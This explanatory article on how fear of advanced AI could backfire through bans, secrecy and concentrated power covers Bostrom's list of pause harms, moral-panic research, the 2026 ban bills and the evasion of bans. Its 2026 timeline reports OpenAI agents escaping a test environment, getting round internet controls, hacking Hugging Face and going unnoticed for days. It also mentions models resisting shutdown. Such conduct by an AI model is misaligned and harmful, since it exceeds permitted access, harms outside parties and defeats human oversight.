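# How fear of advanced AI could backfire through bans, secrecy and blind trust in authority

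## What the worry is and how things stand in December 2026

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could do catastrophic harm, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. Fear of that harm can also do damage. A government may ban work that then continues in secret, a company may hide its mistakes, and frightened voters may give sweeping powers to officials whom nobody checks. Some people who worry about these responses have also spent years warning about AI.

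A fear-driven response is a restriction, an act of concealment or a transfer of power that people adopt mainly because they are alarmed, without weighing its side effects. The term doesn't imply that their fear is mistaken. A town can be right that a flood is coming and still build a levee that sends the water into the next town.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, usually counted in arithmetic operations. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot recall it. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful AI system do what its builders intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as "any intellect that vastly outperforms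 the best human brains in practically every field". A pause is a halt to some kind of AI development that its backers mean to be temporary, and a ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end.

### Three claims that people run together

Complaints about AI alarm usually contain one of three claims, and often all three at once.

The simplest version of the worry is that the fear is exaggerated. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It*, for example, describes the risks of superintelligent AI as "purely theoretical and fictional".

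A different complaint is that the fear is justified but the response to it is poorly designed. Danny Sawyer, who works at Google, holds a view close to this, but in July 2026 signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand AI company employees asking for the means to slow AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Sawyer thought that deliberate slowing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed anyway, believing that a planned approach is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

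*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), argues that even a well-made restriction would do harm. On this account, heavy investment drives AI progress in the short run and investors are easily scared off, so any pause would probably bring an "AI winter", in which the money leaves and may not return. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin.

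Each claim calls for different evidence and leads to different advice. Whether the fear is exaggerated depends on facts about AI, and a failed ban does not prove that what it banned was harmless. People who think a pause would fail because the work would move abroad have a reason to want a stricter pause that covers more countries. The claim that even a well-made restriction does harm can count against restriction when the danger is real, but it rests partly on a value judgment about how bad a future without superintelligence would be.

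### Bostrom's worry, 2023 to 2026

Bostrom did much to bring the danger of superintelligence to public attention, so people noticed when he began to worry that fear of AI could go too far. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read for the British site UnHerd, he mostly discussed dangers, such as governments using AI to work out what each citizen thinks of them, and alignment methods that might stop working once systems become smarter than people. Towards the end he said he had started "slightly worrying" that attention to the risks might overshoot. Stigma could grow so strong that nobody could say anything positive about AI, and something close to a permanent ban could follow, which he called a "permafrost". He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier.

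Part of his reasoning concerned the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If humanity develops advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology, then superintelligence, it has to survive three dangerous transitions. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could handle the other two, leaving humanity with only one to survive. With a hypothetical 10% chance of catastrophe at each transition, the total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, in the first case and 10% in the second.

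That result assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If it carried a 30% risk now and a 5% risk after decades of safety research, the total risk of the long route would be about 23%, and waiting would be safer. Bostrom acknowledged that people need some time to prepare.

The Daily Beast article wrongly presented the interview as an "about-face". Bostrom told Read that AI was more dangerous than most people realised and that concern should still rise somewhat. He wanted the world to "reach the optimal level of concern and stop there".

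By February 2026, the side remark had grown into a working paper, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) described that month in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He models how long to wait for safety research and concludes that moving fast, then pausing briefly before full deployment, would often be best for people alive today.

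Much of the argument in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depends on considering only people alive today. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* recounts that the journalist Steven Levy objected that if AI kills everyone, nobody is born afterwards. Bostrom answered that he was asking a different question, about what would be best for the existing population. In a note above the forum version of the paper, he cautioned that a full judgement on timing would need to consider other important factors that he had not covered. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. None of this weakens the paper's list of ways in which a pause could backfire, because a reader who cares most about future generations has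 just as much reason to avoid a pause that makes catastrophe more likely.

### Fourteen ways a pause could do harm

Late in the paper, Bostrom drops the simplifying assumption that someone can choose when superintelligence arrives. Nobody has that much control, and the methods of gaining it have effects of their own. He then lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. He doesn't group them, but they fall into five categories, and a few would fit in two.

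In the first group, the work moves elsewhere.

1. A pause takes effect, but the developments it targets continue in other places. Work goes underground, or passes to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.
2. Countries agree to pause, and each can gain by cheating while the others comply. Some run covert programmes, or accusations of cheating lead to conflict.

Another group concerns lost oversight.

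3. The call for a pause produces poor or incomplete regulation. Companies tick boxes, useful applications slow down, and the real risks stay where they were.
4. The pause exempts national security, so AI work shifts from civilian to military hands. Destructive uses get more emphasis, the public sees less, AI-assisted coups become likelier, and alignment work may be less competent.

One item is about concentrated control, a danger that the military exemption also raises.

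5. Enforcement of the pause requires a strong apparatus of control, and the world drifts towards totalitarianism.

Four items describe political backlash.

6. Governments ignore the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows. The people who gave the warning lose credibility, and later warnings get less of a hearing.
7. The campaign draws attention to the strategic value of AI, and states compete harder for it.
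8. Agitation breeds extremism. Some people turn violent, and opinion polarises until institutions can no longer pass careful, adaptable safety policy.
9. The campaign provokes AI's supporters. Leading companies and experts close ranks to play down the risk, and safety researchers lose money and influence.

The remaining items describe a halt that ends badly or never ends.

10. The pause comes too early. People decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help.
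11. The pause brings recession and pessimism. People come to see life as a fight over fixed resources, and conflict grows.
12. The world spends longer exposed to the dangers of existing AI, and to other risks, that more advanced AI could have reduced.
13. Hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause. This creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and know-how that becomes usable all at once when the pause ends, and AI then leaps ahead more dangerously than it would have by steady progress. Society has also missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In the extreme case, superintelligence becomes able to run on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern it.
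14. A short moratorium hardens into a permanent ban, or governments extend it again and again without ever saying that it is permanent.

Some of these items are mutually exclusive. A pause cannot both push AI development to other countries and stop everyone from ever building superintelligence, so the number of items is a poor guide to the size of the risk. Bostrom gives no probabilities or historical cases for any of them. He also says a failed campaign might still do some good by bringing more money for safety research or pushing the world to prepare.

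Five of the fourteen (poor regulation, discredited warnings, sharper competition between states, extremism and the closing of ranks) can come from campaigning alone, even if no pause ever happens. The other nine require an actual pause, and several of those result from poor design. A pause that covered every country with large data centres, included militaries, and limited chips and algorithms as well as training would largely avoid displacement, military secrecy and the overhang. But covering all those countries requires inspectors and penalties, and so a stronger apparatus of control. A tightly enforced worldwide halt also leaves nowhere for development to resume, which makes the halt more likely to become permanent.

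Bostrom finds this trade-off when he compares three kinds of pause. A leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no enforcement body and ends by itself when a rival catches up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy, militarisation and the government itself seizing power. It is also more likely to last longer than needed if it grows out of a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it on practical grounds. An international prohibition with effective verification might avoid a loophole for military work, but it is more likely to become permanent. He sees some promise in a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

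Supporters of a strict pause have answers to concerns about enforcement and cost. States have controlled nuclear material for decades without creating a world tyranny. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is fairly unworried that a pause would stop economic growth. In an interview that Tom Reed summarises, he argued that current models are far from fully adopted and that society could spend years learning to use them better. That considerably weakens the concern about a recession, though investors who had paid for future models would still lose money.

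### What AI can do and what the law restricts

AI now makes breakthroughs in research mathematics, does some software engineering at a superhuman level, and finds and exploits real security flaws in software, according to the signed statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No government has banned superintelligence, though bills in the US Congress and the British Parliament would. The restrictions in force are narrower. For example, the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI. The AI 2040 scenario includes a deal between the United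 States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* likens to the calls for a pause in early 2023. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an international standards body for new models. Open-weight models are also in dispute. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, but it wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

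### The case that too little is the larger danger

Many experts think the larger danger is doing too little. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that AI development could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The same month, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare at once for AI's economic effects, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026).

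The employees asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder noted that one of them, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, hoped the tools would not become excessive. The economists warned more about economic upheaval than extinction. Together, the statements are good evidence that many informed people find present preparations inadequate, but much weaker evidence that experts agree on a halt. Bostrom also calls alignment far from solved and the risk still considerable in Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années*, an interview in French.

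People who favor caution often argue that excessive restraints on AI can be lifted later, whereas the destruction of the world by AI can't be undone. Bostrom's permafrost scenario challenges the first claim. Stigma and worldwide enforcement might make the restraints very hard to lift, and deaths during a delay are permanent. He concedes, however, that competition among several developers would probably prevent endless postponement. He is more troubled by the prospect of a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over the timing.

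## How public alarm turns into policy

Five of the harms on Bostrom's list can come from campaigning alone, so how fear spreads matters even if no pause or ban follows. For an incident to lead to a law, people have to hear of it, see it as a sign of something larger and demand action, and a legislator needs to have a proposal ready. Researchers have identified several points in this process where fear can pull policy away from the evidence.

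### How a risk comes to seem likelier

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this can spread through a group as an availability cascade. An event gets wide coverage, and people who remember the coverage judge the risk to be high. They tell others, who now have more reminders of the risk, raise their own estimates and tell more people. Some people join in because they know little about the subject and reasonably treat other people's beliefs as evidence. Others have doubts but keep quiet, since questioning a frightening risk can make them look ignorant or heartless. Kuran and Sunstein called the activists who start or steer a cascade availability entrepreneurs.

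If a thousand people believe a claim because they heard it from one another, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence that the first of them had. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples of such a cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s helped to produce an expensive national clean-up law, although Kuran and Sunstein considered the evidence of harm to residents' health weak. A cascade can also spread a true belief, so finding one does not show whether the danger is real.

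Cascades change how likely people think a harm is. Strong emotion can also make them stop caring how likely it is, which Sunstein called probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested something close to this in an experiment published in 2001. They asked each participant to imagine facing either a 1% or a 99% chance of a bad outcome, and to state the most they would pay to avoid it. The outcome was either losing $20 or getting a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the figures were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a risk 99 times as high.

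The participants only imagined the shock, and emotion may not be the whole explanation. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people find it hard to combine a probability with any outcome that isn't a sum of money, whether or not it frightens them. Whichever explanation is right, someone who ignores probability will overreact to remote dangers and underreact to nearly certain ones. When the chance was 1%, people offered seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the loss, but at 99% they offered little more than half as much.

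A strong response to a small probability doesn't prove that people are ignoring the odds. A 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could justify very costly precautions. A better sign that people are ignoring the odds is that they would demand the same precautions if the chance were one in a billion.

### When a threat becomes an emergency

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), the sociologist Stanley Cohen studied the British reaction to seaside fights between two 1960s youth groups, the mods and the rockers. He described a moral panic as an episode in which people come to define a condition, event or group as a threat to society's values and interests. The press simplifies and exaggerates the threat, and public anxiety grows. Officials and recognised experts then offer diagnoses and remedies, sometimes including new laws, after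 which the problem fades or becomes more visible. The fights were real, but Cohen objected that the coverage presented untypical events as typical.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later defined a moral panic as requiring more concern than the objective harm warrants. This test is hard to apply to superintelligence, because the harm in dispute lies in the future and informed people's estimates of it differ enormously. P. A. J. Waddington raised the general problem in 1986, arguing that writers who diagnosed a moral panic seldom had a standard for how much concern would have been proportionate, which left the phrase useful mainly for polemic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda also expected the villains of a moral panic to look weak and disorganised, whereas the alarm of 2026 concerned companies that were spending tens of billions of dollars.

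The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a different process, securitization, in 1998. Somebody with authority declares that an issue threatens the survival of a state, a people or humanity. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers, secrecy or the suspension of normal debate. Without that acceptance, the speaker has only attempted securitization. A frightening speech is therefore weak evidence that an issue is being handled outside ordinary rules.

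### The order of events in 2026

The sponsors of the American bill to ban superintelligence announced it five days before a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that spread around the world. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* says the bill came "weeks after" the resignation, which is true of the day they introduced it.

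- By 22 May, the campaign group ControlAI had a draft ban for Britain online. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes it as a first step towards an international agreement and promises that supportive lawmakers will soon introduce it.
- Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models under reduced safeguards. The agents got round the controls that kept them off the internet and turned a software-package system into a message board. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Mucahithan Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.
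- On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that only a day earlier OpenAI had described a separate incident, in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.
- On 10 August, Bernie Sanders (2026), an independent US senator, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Sanders cited the intrusion, similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and the first use of AI to create new viruses. The letter asked them to pause, and threatened action in the Senate if they did not.
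- On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report on the intrusion.
- On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, as Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* records.
- On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the British Parliament. The same day Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives".
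- On about 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the British bill.
- On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow improvements in AI capabilities, or "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours.
- On 23 September Sanders and Casar introduced the American bill.

The resignation cannot have caused either bill. The intrusion more plausibly prompted the American one, since Sanders cited it as a reason in both the August letter and the September announcement. But he was already worried before it happened. The findings in his draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), dated 24 March, begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe from unchecked AI. The British draft also predates the intrusion. The political scientist John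 Kingdon described this pattern in the 1980s, writing that advocates keep solutions ready and wait for a problem that will draw attention to them.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, openly called the outcry after the resignation "a prime opportunity" and pointed to the 70 parliamentarians as proof of momentum. This is close to what Kuran and Sunstein meant by an availability entrepreneur, although they applied the term to people with sound causes as well as unsound ones. Coxon's posts, which drew more than 125 million views, may well have brought signatures in faster, but it is unclear how many signatories changed their minds, since ControlAI already had supporters in Parliament in May.

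Calls to slow AI development began before Amodei's essay. In early June, Anthropic proposed slowing or suspending development, and in late July Altman said developers might need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Amodei attributed his new caution to AI's growing ability to improve itself and to the Hugging Face intrusion. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* says Coxon's resignation helped bring anxiety about AI into the mainstream. The resignation may also have affected the timing of Amodei's essay, which came four days later, but the only evidence for this is how close the dates are.

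### Why the alarm stopped short of a ban

Politicians in both countries used the language of survival. Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", and Sanders's letter quoted the head of the CIA comparing AI models to digital nuclear weapons. These were attempts at securitization in the strict sense, but the audience that mattered did not accept them. The British government had declined to back the bill before Sobel presented it, though it was exploring narrower measures against national-security risks, as Patricia Figueiredo (2026) reported that day in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The letter from the 70 lawmakers did not change the government's position, according to Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Sobel's proposal was also a private member's bill, which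 very rarely becomes law without government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

The Republican majority in Washington had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump resisted broad federal oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". Both bills still faced ordinary debate and votes.

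The quickest results were voluntary commitments. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, on the same level as its own employees, so that they could check its safety measures and report on incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

### What the public already thought

Well before the summer, most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%, with 2% saying too slowly, 19% about the right pace and 16% not sure. In a February and March survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 17% expected AI's effect on the country over the next decade to be positive and 42% expected it to be negative, while 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. By early June, most Democrats (71%), Republicans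 (66%) and independents (59%) said AI was advancing too quickly in a poll by YouGov (2026).

Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat it as a pressing political issue. Lakshya Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, but only about 2% did both.

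That gap is hard to reconcile with public panic. Perhaps many respondents gave a casual answer to a strange question, or felt that their vote could not affect the outcome. If they meant what they said, they were underreacting. Either way, the public already thought AI was moving too fast, so the events of the summer could have more effect by making the issue a higher priority, as heavy coverage does.

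Some of the most effective opposition to AI has little to do with extinction. Texas Scorecard (2026) reported that 65% of the 1,397 adults in a March Quinnipiac University poll opposed "the building of an AI data center in their community". The leading reasons were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). A local vote against a data centre may slow AI development, but it is poor evidence that the voters fear superintelligence.

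### Who spreads the fear

Many critics blame AI companies for the alarm. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry itself imposed the story that AI could cause extinction. On this view, Silicon Valley drew on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and encouraged a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. Journalists then assumed that the people building the technology must know best. Others suspect that companies are simply advertising their products by calling them dangerously powerful, and presenting themselves as the safest owners.

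The commercial version of the charge fits Coxon badly. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months with no shares, because they took six months to vest. The charge fits the chief executives better, though still loosely. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so his proposal would let Anthropic continue its main business. A large company can also host permanent outside evaluators more easily than a small rival can. But a company gains little by admitting that its agents broke into somebody else's computers.

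Sincere people can also spread exaggerated fear. Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, accepts that AI leaders mean what they say but considers them zealots with a poor record. In 2019, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI judged the GPT-2 language model too dangerous to release, but it now looks harmless. Sharp also thinks the damage from the Hugging Face intrusion was very limited. The GPT-2 case is a fair reason to discount AI leaders' forecasts, but it has less bearing on the intrusion, which had already happened.

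The opposite accusation is that calling public concern "panic" helps companies that want no rules. A firm facing a licensing regime saves money if legislators dismiss the evidence for licensing as hysteria, and Waddington's objection explains why that label is easy to apply. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in The Fulcrum's *Fear of AI Makes for Bad Policy* that fear made the United States fall behind in nuclear energy and now drives state bans on AI therapy tools. Frazier would rather clarify existing laws and rely on competition than write many new regulations. Many AI developers would welcome that conclusion, but this does not show that he wrote on their behalf or that he is wrong.

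Some people who dismiss the fear still support regulation. An essay in Persuasion calls the takeover scenario a science-fiction trope but argues that independent experts should monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. Industry's position is also more complicated than simply wanting fear or calm. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for restraint while the White House resisted it.

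Fear can also speed up AI development. Coxon warned that AI companies use excessive fear of their rivals, and of China, to justify moving faster. Amodei argued in his essay that declining to build the technology would put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Fear could drive a rushed programme to beat China as much as it could drive a rushed ban.

### How a frightened response can be correct

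How someone came to hold a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. A news story may scare a man into having a mole examined, and the doctor may find cancer in time to treat it, even though the man's fear was a poor guide to his odds.

The events of 2026 can be separated in the same way. Sanders's office quoted the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective" and "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Memorable lines like these drive a cascade. Setting them aside leaves the intrusion, the downloaded repositories and the late discovery, all of which OpenAI confirmed. Sanders's office said that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, but the published dates put the discovery eight days after the Hugging Face intrusion began, although the agents may have broken rules inside OpenAI's own network earlier.

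The confirmed facts are that capable agents running with reduced safeguards escaped a leading company's controls, attacked an outsider, and went unnoticed for days. That is a good reason for stricter isolation and faster disclosure. It is weaker support for Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and it can't be used to determine whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.

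Alarm can also follow the evidence closely. Rishabh Sharma (2026) recounts in *From AI race to AI brakes* that Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious cyberattacks, but changed his mind once they could. Someone who neglected probability would have reacted the same way before and after models gained these abilities.

Miotti writes that once governments grasp the scale of the risk, "things can move very quickly". Speed helps if the danger is close, but it also leaves less time to consider a law's unintended effects. The British draft was public for at least three months before it reached Parliament. Both bills would commit their governments to seek agreements with other countries, so their sponsors had at least considered that work banned at home might continue abroad.

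## Why a ban can move AI work out of sight

Displacement is the movement of a restricted activity to another place, group or method. If a town closes its bars early, for example, drinkers may go to bars across the county line. Some AI work is easy to move, because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy and a researcher can work for a foreign laboratory from home. Training a frontier model is harder to move because it takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings with large power supplies. Whether a ban would stop AI work or only hide it depends mostly on how long training continues to need that much hardware and power.

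### Who stops and who carries on

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made this argument in full in September 2023, six months after an open letter called for a pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Belrose assumed that a realistic pause would cover only some Western countries, since governments would be tempted to stay out or cheat.

Under such a pause, the large, well-known companies stop. They have offices, shareholders and employees who might report them, so governments can easily enforce the law against them. Some of their researchers leave for laboratories in countries that haven't paused, and Belrose expected the least safety-conscious ones to go. Other people set up illegal labs at home and train their models on hardware abroad. Companies that obey the law look for loopholes, perhaps building models with fewer parameters and using them more efficiently.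 Governments outside the pause try to attract the talent and investment.

Developers who carry on despite a ban may be the least careful, for two reasons. Those who respect the law or fear advanced AI drop out, so a higher proportion of those left do neither. Hiding also makes careful work harder, because a secret lab can't invite outside testers, publish what went wrong or call the police when someone steals its model.

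A ban that some developers evade isn't necessarily worse than no ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer has a 90% chance of being first to build a dangerous system and a 10% chance of mishandling it. A careless developer has a 10% chance of being first and a 40% chance of mishandling it. The total risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 13%. If a ban removes the careful developer, the total risk rises only if the careless one's chance of ever building the system is more than 13/40, or about one in three. A hidden lab short of chips, staff and money might fall well below that figure, but a hostile state's military might not.

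Belrose gave no data for these predictions and expected some to be wrong. The prediction about hardware abroad has since come true in a different setting, when Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced American chips rented them in Southeast Asia. Open-weight models have also improved so much that an illegal lab could now start from a strong model instead of training one from scratch.

Belrose was criticising pauses that left out many countries and all hardware, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, has since drafted a treaty that covers both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, agree with Belrose that a partial pause would fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest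 Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What the American bill would prohibit

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. The bill would therefore cover AI at roughly human level, a much lower bar than Bostrom's definition sets.

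Besides banning superintelligence, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who break or circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit property connected with the violation. The bill has not left committee.

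Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would ban much more than superintelligence. It also covers any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models could already automate research to build smarter AI, and could get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. If they are right, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies use now. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has also objected that the definition is too broad.

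According to Tom's Guide, the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. This is compatible with Schlangen's reading, since the bill could allow a modest chatbot but ban models that speed up their makers' research. A court would apply the text of the law, not a press release, and might decide that "automate" means doing the research with no people involved. Until a court ruled, developers would have to guess what was banned, and the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

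### How an unclear line encourages evasion

A company that has just trained a model may be unable to tell whether the model has a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. If the company asks the agency, it may be reporting its own crime. If it tests the model thoroughly, the results may prove that it knew about the trait. Many companies would stop work, but others might move to a country with clearer rules, or carry on quietly and keep fewer records. A company that refused to test its models might still count as reckless, which weakens the incentive to avoid testing but doesn't remove it. Because the bill covers possession, anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model with a listed trait would also have a reason to keep quiet.

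US controls on chip exports are an example. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule didn't expressly cover a chip that stayed in Malaysia and did calculations for a Chinese customer over the internet, so renting appeared to be legal. In November 2026 the department said the 2023 wording had covered rentals all along, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, but by then the rental business had had three years to grow.

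A precise limit has a different weakness, because developers know exactly what they have to stay under. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold, as money launderers do with bank deposits.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is easier to measure. They argue for a broad definition of AI because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent methods it doesn't cover. However, they concede that their wording may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. A broad definition can therefore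 make the ban harder to design around, but it can also encourage people to evade the ban when they don't know whether their work is legal.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns. The decision was sudden, so researchers could measure how people responded. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 GitHub users and compared how output changed in Italy with how it changed in Austria and France. During the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profiles were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of a program. After that, the difference disappeared.

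This result is fragile. Releases are rare, and the estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. Broader measures of coding activity did not change significantly, and neither did the output of Italians who listed no organisation.

The evidence that people looked for a way round the ban is stronger. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other European Union countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52.2 points above the estimate on a 100-point index. Over the week, they averaged 20.6 points above it. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed.

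Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one to reach ChatGPT, and some people may have switched to other tools. The ban applied only to ChatGPT, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) lists Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives that remained accessible. In *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after it began. That figure may understate the effect of losing access, because users who got round the ban would have lost little productivity.

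Italy's experience is good evidence that people can easily evade a national block on an online service. It is weak evidence about evading a ban on training, because anyone can install a VPN in minutes, whereas building a frontier model takes a data centre.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chips should be easier to control than websites because they are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Still, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

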